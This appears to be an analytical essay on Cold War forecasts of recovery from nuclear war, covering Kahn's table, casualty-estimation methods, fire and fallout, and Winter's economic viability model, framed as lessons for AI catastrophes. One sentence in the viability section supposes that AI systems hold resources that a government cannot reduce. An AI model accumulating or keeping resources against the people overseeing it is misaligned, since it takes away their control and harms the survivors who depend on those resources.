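# Cold War forecasts of recovery from nuclear war: what they got right and wrong, and what they teach about comparing AI catastrophes

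## What recovery analysts were asked, and how their answers can be judged

Postattack recovery analysis is the study of whether, and how fast, a country could rebuild after a nuclear attack. It developed in the United States in the 1950s, when thermonuclear weapons meant one attack could destroy most of the country's large cities, and it continued into the 1980s. Economists, engineers, physicists, physicians and sociologists took part, mostly under government contract. They estimated how many people would survive an attack and how much food and industry would remain, and then whether the survivors could restart production before the stocks ran out. No nuclear war has tested their forecasts. Present-day claims that civilisation would recover from a catastrophe, including one caused by AI, are also untested.

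### Who did the work, and for whom

The RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, funded an early study itself. RAND strategist Herman Kahn and his colleagues, a team of about 20 professionals, spent an average of four months each on it. RAND issued the results in July 1958, and Kahn explained them to Congress in June 1959. His testimony appears in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). RAND economists took the subject further. In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) compared surviving resources with survivors' needs. He expected a period of privation but saw no historical ground for pessimism about ultimate recovery.

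Other contractors also studied recovery. The Stanford Research Institute (1968) worked on a method that treats the nation as three interacting systems, economic, political and social, whose parts include 23 major institutions. At the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded in 1961 after leaving RAND, Brown (1968), in *Emergency Mobilization for Postattack Reorganization*, examined how a damaged country might reorganise itself. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit adviser to the Pentagon, also contributed. The main customers were the civil defence agencies, above all the Office of Civil Defense (later the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency) and the Office of Emergency Planning.

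Much of what is known about the scale of recovery research comes from *Recovery From Nuclear Attack* (Greene, Stokley and Christian, 1979), a review for the newly formed Federal Emergency Management Agency. The Defense Civil Preparedness Agency and its predecessor spent more than $17 million on contract research into recovery between 1963 and 1973, and the agency's library held 369 reports from that work. About half concerned radiation, with 101 on radiological phenomena and 83 on countermeasures. Another 62 covered the repair of damaged facilities, 36 health and welfare, and 87 were "systems studies". After 1973 the agency turned to planning the evacuation of cities, and new recovery research almost stopped for several years.

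Interest returned in 1978, as Congress argued over arms control. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for a study that would put "abstract measures of strategic power into more comprehensible terms", and the Office of Technology Assessment responded with *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). Federal agencies were still paying for reviews of the field in the late 1980s, including Hill's *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (1987) from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

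### What the answers were for

The most immediate use of recovery forecasts was in deciding about shelters, because a shelter programme was worth its cost only if the people it protected could survive afterwards. Jack Greene, then at the Office of Civil Defense and later first author of the 1979 review, argued in the Office's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Postattack Recovery from Nuclear War* (1967) that it was "patently futile" to save people from an attack "only to lose them afterward to starvation or disease".

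Kahn had made a similar case to Congress, asking for an additional $500 million for civil defence. This included $100 million for radiation meters, $150 million for fallout protection in existing buildings and $75 million for preliminary work on a range of shelter programmes. He also wanted the government to redirect its stockpiles towards survival and recuperation after a war. He thought multi-billion-dollar construction could wait until research had settled whether recovery was feasible.

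The forecasts also mattered for deterrence. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) included long-term recuperation among the things leaders might weigh when deciding whether to go to war. He distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from deterring an extreme provocation, such as a large Soviet attack on Western Europe. He thought civil defence added little to the first, which relied simply on the threat to hit back. The second was harder because the United States would have to threaten to strike first and then absorb the Soviet reply. Soviet planners would believe that threat only if they thought American leaders expected their country to survive. In a magazine extract from the same work, Kahn argued that the country therefore needed "a capability for fighting and surviving wars" as well as a secure retaliatory force.

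Estimates of deaths circulated even more widely. According to the National Security Archive, a research library that publishes declassified documents, government agencies used them in war plans, force requirements and arms control decisions, and the estimates often left out important effects of the explosions.

An optimistic forecast was useful to people who wanted shelters or a firmer foreign policy. That is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make it false. Greene and colleagues suspected there was also a bias toward pessimism. Some people found it reassuring to think that everyone "knew" nuclear war would end the human species, because then no sane person would start one. Those people could see a forecast of recovery as a threat.

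### Kahn's table

The best-known product of the field is a table in Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which grew out of lectures at Princeton in 1959. The table, titled "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", pairs numbers of deaths with the years the economy would need to recuperate. The death tolls start at two million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) reports that Kahn thought the public had found it difficult in the early 1950s to tell a war with 2 million deaths from one with 100 million, but could do so by the end of the decade. The word "distinguishable" mattered because, although every row was a catastrophe, a government that could influence which one came about had a duty to try.

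That argument needs only the column of deaths. The column of years implies a much stronger claim, that someone can calculate how long recuperation takes. Kahn's 1959 testimony to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gives some idea of what lay behind such numbers. He said that with reasonable preparations, the economy might recover to about half its prewar level within the first year and to its full prewar level in 5 to 15 years.

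Kahn divided the United States into an "A country", made up of the 50 to 100 largest cities, and a "B country", made up of everything else. The B country had well over 100 million people and a great deal of wealth. If an attack completely destroyed the A country, he said, the B country could probably survive, and could rebuild the A country in something like ten years. But he told the committee that "we have no faith in that calculation", and that it was one "which nobody knows how to make". He did not know whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

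Kahn also acknowledged a gap in the method. His team had studied several kinds of damage one at a time. It believed that the country could cope with the fallout if there were no other damage, rebuild the cities if it had evacuated them beforehand and suffered nothing else, and carry on after losing a third of its people if that were the only loss. The team had never studied what would happen if all of these came together, which Kahn called "a very important question". He believed "moderately strongly" that the interactions would not be crucial in an attack of the size the committee was studying, but he was certain that they would matter in a larger one.

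These separate cases also cast doubt on the form of the table. An attack on evacuated cities would kill few people but wreck much of the country's capital stock (its buildings, machines and infrastructure). Heavy fallout on people without shelter would do roughly the reverse. Two wars with the same death toll could leave very different amounts to rebuild, so the death toll alone cannot determine how many years recovery would take.

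### From an attack to a verdict

Whatever its method, a full estimate of recovery has to pass through seven steps.

1. Attack: the analyst chooses the number and size of the weapons, their targets, and whether they explode in the air or at the surface.
2. Damage: data on weapon effects turn those explosions into wrecked buildings, fires and fallout.
3. Survivors: the analyst estimates how many people are alive, where they are, what skills they have and how many are injured.
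4. Stocks: a count of the remaining food, fuel and medicine gives the time before they run out.
5. Production: the analyst works out what the surviving workers and factories could make in that time, and afterwards.
6. Institutions: production on paper becomes production in fact only if there is enough money, law, government and trust for people to work and trade.
7. Verdict: the analyst compares the result with some standard of recovery.

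The attack at the top of the list is always an assumption, and it affects everything below it. Strategists distinguish a counterforce attack, which aims at military forces, from a countervalue attack, which aims at cities and industry. Speakers at the 1967 symposium received two hypothetical attacks as a common starting point. One, CIVLOG, used 445 weapons with a total yield of almost 2,000 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), and most of that yield fell on military targets. The other, UNCLEX, used 800 weapons with a total yield of about 3,500 megatons. Half of its weapons went to military targets, a quarter to population and a quarter to industry, but the population targets took almost half of the yield.

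The Office of Emergency Planning designed UNCLEX in 1966 because it needed a heavier unclassified attack. James Pettee, who presented both attacks at an Office of Civil Defense symposium, said that most of the older unclassified patterns, such as those for exercises in the late 1950s, were by then "so light as to be misleadingly unrealistic". Greene told the same symposium that hypothetical attacks were "our only stand-ins for reality" and were necessarily somewhat arbitrary.

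The choice of attack can largely determine the verdict on recovery. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 congressional study available online at the Atomic Archive, found that economic viability "would not be at issue" after a pure counterforce attack, because an attacker who seeks no economic damage is unlikely to create the shortages that hold up recovery. For a large attack that also hit economic targets, the study left the outcome open. Recovery would depend on whether enough people and resources survived and whether the survivors could organise themselves.

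The steps also proceed at different speeds. Greene and colleagues described recovery as an obstacle course and gave rough dates for each hurdle. Shortages of food, water and shelter would be most severe between 5 and 50 days after the attack, epidemics between two weeks and a year, and economic breakdown at one to two years. Late effects of radiation would follow at 5 to 20 years and ecological effects at 10 to 50, while genetic damage would last for several generations. The hurdles interact, since hungry people who leave shelter to look for food receive a larger dose of radiation. A study that ends a month or even two years after the attack leaves out the later hurdles.

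### What would count as recovery

The last step requires a standard, and analysts never agreed on one. Greene and colleagues considered seven candidates for a working definition.

| Recovery as a return to | What Greene and colleagues said about it |
|---|---|
| The prewar state of affairs: same population, political system and economy | It would take several decades without massive immigration, and taken literally would mean recreating slums and unemployment |
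| The prewar standard of living, as gross national product per head | Ten survivors living at this level would satisfy it |
| The prewar position in the world | Carthage never recovered from defeat, but Germany and Japan lost a war and recovered dramatically |
| Prewar values, meaning political and economic liberty | It probably depends on first regaining a strong position among nations |
| The prewar military position | No country can pursue it without regard to the economic and political consequences |
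| A healthy environment | It could mean either that no effects remain visible or that nature has reached a new balance that still meets human needs |
| The prewar make-up of the population by age, sex and profession | Nobody can know in advance what make-up a viable society needs |

Output per head is total output divided by population, so deaths raise it if output holds up. If an attack killed half the people and destroyed half of production, output per head would not change, and by that measure the country would recover on the first day. Measured by total output, recovery would require production to double, which takes about 14 years at a growth rate of 5 per cent a year. Kahn used both measures within a few lines of his testimony. He gave 5 to 15 years for a return to prewar levels, and added that the economy "on a per capita basis" would probably not fall below the levels of 1930–40,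 except perhaps in the first year.

Greene and colleagues gave up on defining recovery. They reasoned that the survivors would set their own goals, so it was more useful to ask what conditions those survivors would need. They borrowed two from the analyst Bernard Sobin: hardly anyone who lived through the shelter period should die because the economy fails, and future production should be enough to meet the needs of the government and the population indefinitely. This is close to what the economist Sidney Winter meant by viability, an economy's ability to feed its workers, meet its fixed claims and replace worn-out capital without outside aid.

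This standard is much lower than a return to the prewar level. A poor farming country with a quarter of its former population could meet it. The 1979 review used "recovery" in roughly this sense when it concluded that research had found no single factor that would preclude recovery. A reader who took that to mean the America of 1979 could be restored would have read more into the conclusion than it stated.

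### Judging forecasts that nothing has tested

The forecasts can't be checked against an outcome, because the nuclear war they considered never happened. There are still three ways to test them, and each leads to a different kind of criticism.

One way to judge an estimate is to ask whether later science contradicted it. Greene and colleagues could not rule out some change in climate after a very large exchange, but they expected it to be temporary because most of the particles would fall out of the atmosphere fairly quickly. Researchers can check this physical claim without a war. If the claim is wrong, so is that step of the estimate, and everything that depended on the step needs redoing.

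Another way to judge a study is to ask whether its conclusion depended on an arbitrary assumption. Every study contains arbitrary assumptions, and many do no harm. A reader can test one by varying it within the range that the analysts themselves thought reasonable, for instance from CIVLOG to UNCLEX, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the conclusion mainly reflects the assumption, and readers can learn very little about recovery from it.

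It also matters whether an estimate left out something that the analysts themselves thought decisive. Readers can check this from the caveats, without hindsight. One example is the question of combined effects, which Kahn left untouched. Another is in the foreword to the 1967 proceedings, which reports that current studies had concluded that economic recovery could be fairly rapid, "provided there were no management problems", although the participants expected the most serious problems to be in management. An estimate with such an omission may be sound within its limits, but it answers a narrower question than the one the government had asked.

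A forecast could pass all three tests and still be wrong, because something nobody thought of might stop recovery. It could also fail one and be right by luck. The tests can show only how well supported a forecast was.

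## Estimating deaths, destruction and radiation

Every recovery study had to estimate how many people and factories would survive an attack, and analysts mostly did this by drawing circles on a map. For each weapon, they calculated how far a given blast pressure would reach. They looked up how many people and how much industry lay within that distance and applied a rate of death or damage. Then they accounted for fallout and entered what remained into the economic model.

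### Circles of blast pressure

Analysts measured blast as overpressure, the pressure above normal atmospheric pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). At 5 psi, the blast puts a load of more than 180 tons on the wall of a typical two-storey house and brings winds of about 160 miles an hour. Most houses collapse. A human body can withstand up to 30 psi, so blast kills mainly by bringing buildings down on people or throwing people against things. Estimating the death rate at a given pressure therefore partly means guessing how buildings will hold up.

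*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 congressional study, works through an example in which a one-megaton weapon explodes at ground level in Detroit, at night and without warning.

| Distance from the explosion | Overpressure | People living there | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.7 miles | Over 12 psi | 70,000 | 70,000 | 0 |
| 1.7 to 2.7 miles | 5 to 12 psi | 250,000 | 130,000 | 100,000 |
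| 2.7 to 4.7 miles | 2 to 5 psi | 400,000 | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| 4.7 to 7.4 miles | 1 to 2 psi | 600,000 | 0 | 150,000 |

The deaths come to 220,000. In working hours they would be about 130,000 higher, because the population of the downtown area rises from about 15,000 to more than 200,000. Most calculations missed this increase because they relied on the census, which records where people live. The congressional analysts pointed out that people in the United States are never all at home at the same time.

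Many studies replaced the separate rates with a "cookie-cutter" rule, under which everyone inside the 5 psi circle dies and everyone outside it lives. This was an approximation, which assumed that survivors inside the circle would roughly equal deaths outside it. In the Detroit example, about 120,000 people inside the circle survive and only 20,000 outside it die, so the rule would give 320,000 deaths, or 100,000 too many. The rule would be too pessimistic if blast were the only danger, but large weapons also start fires.

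### How far out to draw the line

*Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, 1987), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed how much depends on the choice of circle. Its example was a 550-kiloton warhead, a type common on Soviet missiles and about 40 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. If it exploded in the air, the 5 psi circle would have a radius of 3.6 miles and an area of about 40 square miles.

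Death rates from Hiroshima, matched by blast pressure, are too low for the larger weapon because the area exposed to intense heat grows faster with yield than the area exposed to blast. At Hiroshima the pressure was 5 psi about a mile out, where each square centimetre received about 12 calories of heat and about 30 per cent of the people died. The larger weapon produces the same pressure at 3.6 miles, but the heat there is about 30 calories per square centimetre, enough to ignite clothing and ordinary building materials. The area exposed to at least a given blast pressure grows as Y^(2/3), where Y is the yield, while the area exposed to at least a given heat grows almost in proportion to Y. A fortyfold increase in yield therefore multiplies the blast area by about 12 and the heat area by nearly 40.

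Theodore Postol, then at Stanford University, proposed basing the circle on heat instead. He expected separate fires to merge into one mass fire wherever the heat reached 10 calories per square centimetre. The dead would include nearly everyone inside that line but few people outside it. For the 550-kiloton weapon, the line is 6 miles from the centre and encloses about 100 square miles (113 before rounding).

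Sastry and colleagues found Postol's limit reasonable but used a compromise. They counted everyone within 3.6 miles as dead, and half the people between 3.6 and 6 miles as dead and the other half as injured. If people are spread evenly, 70 per cent of those in the 100 square miles die. About 130 million Americans lived in 17,000 square miles of urban land, which 170 such weapons could cover. The compromise therefore gives about 90 million deaths, compared with 52 million under the cookie-cutter rule and nearly all 130 million under Postol's limit. The gap would be smaller in real cities, where people crowd towards the centre, but it would still be very large, and many readers of a casualty estimate would never have noticed which rule was used.

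The compromise applied only to people. For buildings, Sastry and colleagues kept the 5 psi limit, so factories that burned down beyond 3.6 miles still counted as working capacity. Their economic model took as input the share of buildings, equipment and inventories lost in each industry. In industries with robust equipment, such as primary metals, they assumed that half the equipment inside a destroyed building would survive. They also omitted fallout from the simulation because they had no reliable way to represent its effect on the economy.

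### Why planners left fire out

Military planners reasonably counted only blast, because they wanted to be sure of destroying a target and fire damage depends on weather and construction. They treated any fire damage as a bonus. Leaving out fire was cautious for planning an attack, but it made estimates of survivors optimistic. The congressional analysts therefore warned civilian readers that actual damage would probably exceed the military figures.

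The historian Lynn Eden thinks planners left out fire more from habit than from caution. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr 2004) sets out her account alongside declassified documents. By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence had a numerical system for predicting blast damage, and nuclear tests continued to refine it. Before a test in March 1953, the testers made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast properly. In November 1960 George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, told President Eisenhower that the new war plan measured damage only by blast and neglected fire and fallout. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, made a similar complaint. The planning staff replied in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur".

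In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a method for predicting mass fires. The deputy director of the planning staff, who regarded fire damage as a bonus ("fire is gravy"), cancelled the research in the early 1990s.

In *Whole World on Fire*, a review of Eden's book of that name, Peter Zimmerman accused her of seeing a conspiracy. He offered a simpler explanation, that planners had no reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. Eden (2005) replied in *Book Review on Fire* that she had argued against conspiracy and that her subject was entrenched ways of thinking in organisations. Brode (2005), who had spent the first decades of his career on blast, supported her in a separate letter under the same heading. He wrote that structural engineers had helped to design the targeting method, but no comparable experts on fire had taken part. Zimmerman is probably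 right that the method for calculating fires did not exist, but Brode's letter suggests this was because, for decades, hardly anyone put as much effort into fire as into blast.

The number of deaths missed because of the omission is harder to estimate. Burr reports Eden's "very conservative estimate" that mass fires double the damage. *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*, a notice from FSI, her institute at Stanford, quotes her as writing that a firestorm would extend two to five times farther than blast damage. Postol's limit for the 550-kiloton weapon is lower, at 1.7 times as far. Zimmerman pointed to survey maps of Hiroshima showing that blast destroyed a much larger area than fire, but Brode held that the survey's records of fire agree with modern predictions.

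American cities may also burn less readily than those bombed in the Second World War. The congressional analysts reported that experts thought a firestorm needed at least 8 pounds of fuel per square foot. Hamburg had 32, a neighbourhood of two-storey brick rowhouses has about 5, and a typical American suburb has about 2. Postol, however, expected mass fires even in lightly built cities. If he was right, estimates based only on blast missed more than half the deaths in some attacks, but they missed far fewer if the fuel threshold holds.

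The omission also affected estimates of damage to industry. Brode and a colleague argued in 1983 that fire does "more complete and permanent damage" than blast. Analysts had expected repairs to contribute a good deal to recovery. In *Environmental Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a Hudson Institute report, Ayres (1965) reasoned that repairing a partly damaged plant is easier and cheaper than building a new one. But if fire guts a plant after blast has damaged it, there may be little left to repair.

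### Fallout

Analysts knew far more about radiation. By 1979 the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors had allocated about $1.5 billion to radiation research over 30 years, many times what the civil defence agency spent on recovery as a whole. Greene and colleagues estimated that in a major attack on military and industrial targets, a third of Americans would die from blast or heat and a sixth from fallout. Another sixth would be injured, and a third would be unhurt.

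Fallout is dust that an explosion at or near the ground sucks up, makes radioactive and drops downwind. It is most dangerous at first, and its intensity falls tenfold each time its age grows sevenfold. Compared with one hour after the explosion, the intensity is a tenth after 7 hours, a hundredth after 49 hours and a thousandth after two weeks.

A place that starts at 1,000 rem an hour would thus be at about 1 rem an hour after two weeks. (A rem is a unit of biological damage from radiation.) A dose of 450 rem within a few days kills about half the people who receive it, while less than 50 rem causes no noticeable symptoms. Somebody who left shelter after two weeks and stayed outdoors would still receive 50 rem in a little over two days. With a radiation meter, the same person could work outside for an hour or two a day and keep the dose low. This is why Kahn had asked Congress to pay for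 meters, and why Greene and colleagues wrote that without instruments all efforts to control exposure were "doomed to failure". In 1979 they still thought there were too few meters.

When combining the fallout and blast calculations, analysts customarily picked the effect most likely to kill at each distance and ignored the others. That works fairly well for immediate deaths, but it leaves out people who die later from two injuries they could have survived separately. In animal experiments, radiation doses above 100 rem impaired the blood's ability to support recovery from burns. The congressional analysts knew of no accepted way to estimate such deaths, so most calculations left them out.

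### Cancer and inherited damage

By the 1970s, research had refuted several popular fears about radiation. Some ground near surface explosions would stay highly radioactive for many years, but decay or decontamination would make much of the rest usable within weeks or months, so fallout would not turn the country into a wasteland for generations. Greene and colleagues reported that most strontium-90, a long-lived product of the explosions that collects in bone, never enters the food chain, and that researchers had found ways to decontaminate food. Survivors would therefore not inevitably die of bone cancer from it, as was commonly feared in the 1950s. The geneticist H. J. Muller had shown that mutations caused by radiation have the same effects as those from other causes, so radiation would make familiar disorders more common rather than produce new kinds of monstrous births.

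The numbers have proved less accurate than the general picture. Charles Dunham of the National Academy of Sciences told the 1967 symposium that the "upper limiting case" was 20,000 extra cases of leukaemia a year for 15 to 20 years, followed by 20,000 cases of other cancers a year for decades. He assumed 100 million survivors with an average dose of 100 roentgens, or roughly 100 rem. Even if the later cancers continued for 50 years, his figures add up to at most 1.4 million cases.

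Twelve years later, the congressional analysts estimated that 50 rem would give fatal cancer to between 0.4 and 2.5 per cent of a large population. Dunham's dose was twice as high, which implies 0.8 to 5 million deaths. A new National Academy of Sciences report appeared as their study was going to press, and its risk figures would narrow the range to about 1.3 to 4.5 million. The figure Dunham had called an upper limit was now close to the bottom of the range, but Greene and colleagues still repeated it at the end of 1979. Even the new range was provisional, because the youngest survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still in their thirties and most of their cancers had yet to appear.

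Dunham also expected inherited damage to be lost in the "background noise" of ordinary disorders, but this forecast was less secure. Estimates of the dose that would double the rate of genetic disorders ran from 20 to 200 rem in the congressional study and from 50 to 250 rem in the new academy report. His average dose of 100 rem falls within both ranges, so analysts in 1979 could not rule out a doubling, although they found it very hard to predict how the mutations would appear in later generations.

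None of this changes the main conclusion that late radiation effects would not by themselves prevent recovery. Five million cancer deaths over several decades would be terrible, but 100 million survivors could still farm and manufacture. The conclusion depends on the average dose, which depends on how well people used shelter. The congressional analysts added that their results might not apply if an attacker set out to create very high radiation levels.

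### Who would be left to work

In the last step, forecasters estimated the workforce from the number of survivors, usually with little comment. Greene and colleagues wrote of losing perhaps half or more of industrial capacity and of a "similar reduction" in the labour force. If workers and machines fall by the same share, each remaining worker has as much equipment as before. The economy is then a smaller copy of the old one, but only if the survivors have roughly the same mix of skills as the dead. The damage figures that Sastry and colleagues used in their model included the shares of people killed and injured, but not their occupations.

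Greene and colleagues expected a smaller share of doctors, executives and public administrators to survive than of the population as a whole, because these groups tend to live in large cities. They listed a disproportionate loss of managers and highly skilled workers among the possible causes of economic breakdown. For a heavy attack on industrial cities, Sastry and colleagues thought that 75 to 95 per cent of doctors would be killed or badly hurt, and that more than 65 per cent of the population would die within a week. Doctors would be needed most at this time, but if the injured ones could not work, there would be between a seventh and seven-tenths as many per person as before the war.

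The number of people free to work would change as well. Greene and colleagues expected the very old and the very young to die in greater proportion, which would raise the share of working-age adults. But there would also be more orphans and other dependants, and uninjured people would have to nurse the injured. The congressional analysts noted that surviving equipment might need skills and materials that no longer existed, and judged that the country would be much weaker than the sum of its remaining assets and skills implied. Ayres had been more hopeful, reasoning that rebuilders can draw on existing skill and knowledge and need not repeat old mistakes. That argument would hold best if people had left the cities before the attack, since doctors and engineers would then survive even where their hospitals and factories did not.

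## The race between rebuilding and running out of food

Whether a country could rebuild after a nuclear war would depend on more than how many workers and factories survived. The survivors would live at first on food and fuel from before the war, and production would have to restart before those stocks ran out. At RAND, Sidney Winter worked out what this would take in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963), which examined how the surviving resources could support the population permanently. He studied the limits that resources and technology would place on production, and mostly left aside how people would organise it. He did not predict the course of events after a war.

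### What makes an economy viable

Hill quotes Winter's definition in full. An economy is viable if it is working and can do three things without outside help:

1. give workers and their families enough to keep them productive and willing to go on working
2. meet any fixed claims on output, such as defence or support for disabled people, that national policy lays down
3. maintain the capital stock, including inventories, that these tasks require.

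Rations that only kept workers alive would not be enough, because people also need a reason to keep working. A country would also not be viable if it got through one year by running its machines until they broke.

### The threshold

Winter turned the definition into an equation:

L f(K/L) = cL + dK + R

- L is the number of surviving workers.
- K is the capital stock.
- f(K/L) is the output of one worker in a year, which depends on how much capital each worker has. More capital raises it, but each addition raises it by less than the one before.
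- c is what a worker needs for subsistence in a year.
- d is the share of the capital stock that wears out in a year, so dK is the cost of replacing it.
- R is the total of the fixed claims in a year.

The left side is everything the economy produces, and the right side is all the claims on that output. For a given number of workers and a given set of claims, the two sides balance at a particular level of capital, which Winter called K*. An economy with more capital than K* has output left over to invest, so it produces more the next year, while an economy exactly at K* stagnates.

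If capital is below K* and there are no stocks, the economy cannot cover its needs. If it leaves worn-out machines unreplaced, it will produce even less the next year. If it feeds workers less, they will do less work or leave, which also widens the gap between output and needs.

Stocks of food give the economy a chance to recover. While people eat from the stocks, the output that would have fed them can go into repairs and new machines. An initial stock of S₀ lasts S₀/(cL) years. If capital reaches K* within that time, the economy is viable. If it doesn't, people have to live on current output before there is enough of it. Winter described this as "a race" between rebuilding capital and using up inventories.

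### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Winter. The workforce is one unit, and output per worker is the square root of capital per worker, so one unit of capital produces one unit of output a year. Subsistence takes 0.5 units of output a year, 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year, and fixed claims take 0.1 units a year. K* solves √K = 0.5 + 0.05K + 0.1, which gives about 0.38.

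Suppose 0.25 units of capital survive. Output is then 0.5, which feeds the workers but leaves nothing to replace worn-out machines or meet the fixed claims. Even if the government dropped every claim, capital would shrink by 5 per cent in the first year, and output would fall below subsistence.

Suppose people live on stocks while all spare output goes into investment. After replacing worn-out capital and meeting fixed claims, the economy can invest about 0.39 units a year, rising to 0.5 as capital grows. It reaches the threshold in about 3.6 months, so stocks need to last only that long. This is the best case, because if people ate some of the early output, capital would grow more slowly and the country would need more stocks in total.

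If fixed claims rise to 0.3, K* rises to about 0.70 and the country needs about 16 months of stocks, because capital has more than three times as far to grow and investment starts at less than half the previous rate. This is a large change in the claims, from a fifth of initial output to three-fifths, but smaller changes can also decide the outcome.

| Surviving capital | Fixed claims a year | Threshold K* | Months of stocks needed |
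|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 3.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 5.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 7.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 8.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 16.1 |

A country with five months of food stocks would recover in the first case and collapse in all the others. Losing one-fifth of the surviving capital is enough to turn recovery into collapse, and analysts who left out fire could easily have overestimated the surviving capital by that much.

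With fixed claims of 0.3 and less than about 0.09 units of capital, no amount of food would be enough for recovery. Output would not cover both the claims and the replacement of machines even if nobody ate any of it, so capital would keep shrinking until the government reduced the claims.

### What losing the race would mean

The 1979 congressional study at the Atomic Archive also described a race, "with economic viability as the prize". If stocks ran out before production recovered, consumption would fall to the level of new production. Hungry people would then produce less, and consumption would fall again. The study predicted that this spiral would stop eventually, but that the United States might by then have returned to the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages.

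Winter's equation suggests that the spiral would stop partly because deaths leave more capital for each survivor. In the example with 0.25 units of capital and fixed claims of 0.1, the economy balances again once the workforce has shrunk to about 0.43, a loss of 57 per cent. Without fixed claims, a loss of 5 per cent would be enough. With claims of 0.3, the economy never balances, because no workforce of any size could produce that much beyond its own subsistence. These figures are optimistic because they depend on the machines staying in repair throughout the famine.

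Fixed claims do so much damage because they don't shrink with the population, so each survivor bears a larger share. A government could cut its own claims, but in a catastrophe whose cause persists, it might be unable to reduce the resources held by AI systems.

Winter thought that a collapse would probably begin before the food ran out. In *The Federal Role in Postattack Economic Organization*, a paper for the 1967 symposium on recovery, he criticised calculations based only on what the body needs. An analyst who also assumes very effective rationing, and blames lost production mainly on physical damage, will easily conclude that viability is not at risk. Winter found it more plausible that hungry people would leave useful work for the black market, or join mobs looking for food. Whole regions might also stop cooperating with the rest of the country. He advised analysts to ask when the cry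 "Every man for himself!" would become persuasive, rather than how long the food would last.

In his model's terms, the number of workers can fall sharply even if nobody dies. The date when stocks run out is therefore the latest possible deadline, and the real one could be much earlier.

Winter expected the course of events to depend largely on what happened between three and nine months after the attack. He thought production of some foods would have to resume quite early to keep diets adequate, and that the country would need some new feed grain by the second growing season. Refined petroleum was a particular worry because refineries are vulnerable and both farming and transport depend on fuel. A country with plenty of stored grain could still lack the fuel to plant or deliver enough of it.

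Hurrying would also do harm. According to the congressional study at the Atomic Archive, a government trying to reach viability would have far less margin for error than in peacetime, and any delay would add to the deaths. It would sacrifice some public health by restarting production early in contaminated areas and feeding people contaminated food when there was nothing else.

### Why the model is too optimistic

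Winter warned that anyone who used his model to judge real cases would probably get "overoptimistic results". The model adds up all labour into one quantity and all capital into another, as if any worker could use any machine. In a real attack, the mixture of what survived would not suit the needs of the economy. Hill lists several reasons:

- An attack might destroy far more of one kind of asset than of others, such as petroleum refineries.
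- The surviving machines might not match the skills of the surviving workers.
- The assets might be in the wrong places.
- People would want different goods from those they bought before the war.

Suppose that, in the example, half the workers live in a region with four-fifths of the surviving capital, the other half live in a region with the remaining fifth, and neither workers nor machines can move. Total output is then about 5 per cent lower than the simple formula gives, because workers in the poorer region have too few machines. If new capital is split between the regions in the same proportions, the country needs 5 months of stocks instead of 3.6, even if the regions share their food freely.

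This makes the model more informative when it predicts collapse. If an economy would collapse even with interchangeable workers and machines, it would almost certainly collapse in reality, unless outside help arrived or the government cut its claims. A predicted recovery means only that the total quantities of labour and capital would not prevent one.

### How heavy an attack would threaten viability

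Winter tentatively judged how heavy an attack would make viability unlikely for a country that had made no preparations. The outcome depends on preparations as well as the number of weapons, because the stocks a country holds before the war determine how much time it has to rebuild, and protecting machinery reduces how much it must rebuild.

The choice of targets also matters. According to the congressional study at the Atomic Archive, a pure counterforce attack would not threaten viability. Hill reports that in 1971 Laurino and Dresch, at the Stanford Research Institute, distinguished four levels of viability: adequate, imbalanced, austere and moribund. In an imbalanced economy, most industries have enough capacity, but the system as a whole cannot function at the required level. An austere economy has only enough capacity to sustain the survivors. Laurino and Dresch thought that the Soviet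 Union of the early and mid-1970s could reduce the United States to the imbalanced level, but would have to change its objectives to reduce the country to the austere level. On their scale, mismatches between industries cause trouble before the economy runs short of capacity overall. Winter's model, which treats capital as a single quantity, cannot represent those mismatches.

Another paper in the proceedings of the 1967 symposium reported that studies of agriculture, food processing, metals and petroleum had found enough surviving stocks and capacity to meet austere minimum needs until production could grow. But it warned that the margin of safety was so small that mismanagement could lead to complete economic collapse.

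It also discussed how shelters could reduce income per head after an attack, possibly to between 10 and 20 per cent of its prewar level, because they save people but not factories. In the worked example, if a fifth more workers survive with the same 0.25 units of capital and fixed claims of 0.1, K* rises from 0.38 to 0.43. Stocks must then last 4.3 months instead of 3.6, and there are more people to feed, so the country needs about 40 per cent more food. In an economy this short of machines, an extra worker adds less to output than he or she eats. This is a strong reason to store food and protect machinery as well as build shelters, but it does not justify leaving people without shelters.

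### Who would organise the work

The equation also assumes that someone brings workers and machines together, and that all spare output goes into rebuilding. In practice, hungry people would have to go without part of what they produced so that others could repair a refinery. According to the congressional study at the Atomic Archive, organisation would be the most serious problem. People would not go to work if they feared looters would empty their homes, and they would need some form of payment they trusted.

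The government's National Plan of 1964 called for federal authorities to take "pervasive direction and control" of resources after an attack. Winter objected that this control would come too late, because an organisation formed after the attack was unlikely to be well staffed, let alone working smoothly, within the three to nine months that mattered. He pointed out that in the Second World War the United States had needed time and many false starts to get its main system for allocating materials working, even though the country was undamaged. The task would be far harder after a nuclear attack, and many of the experts might be dead.

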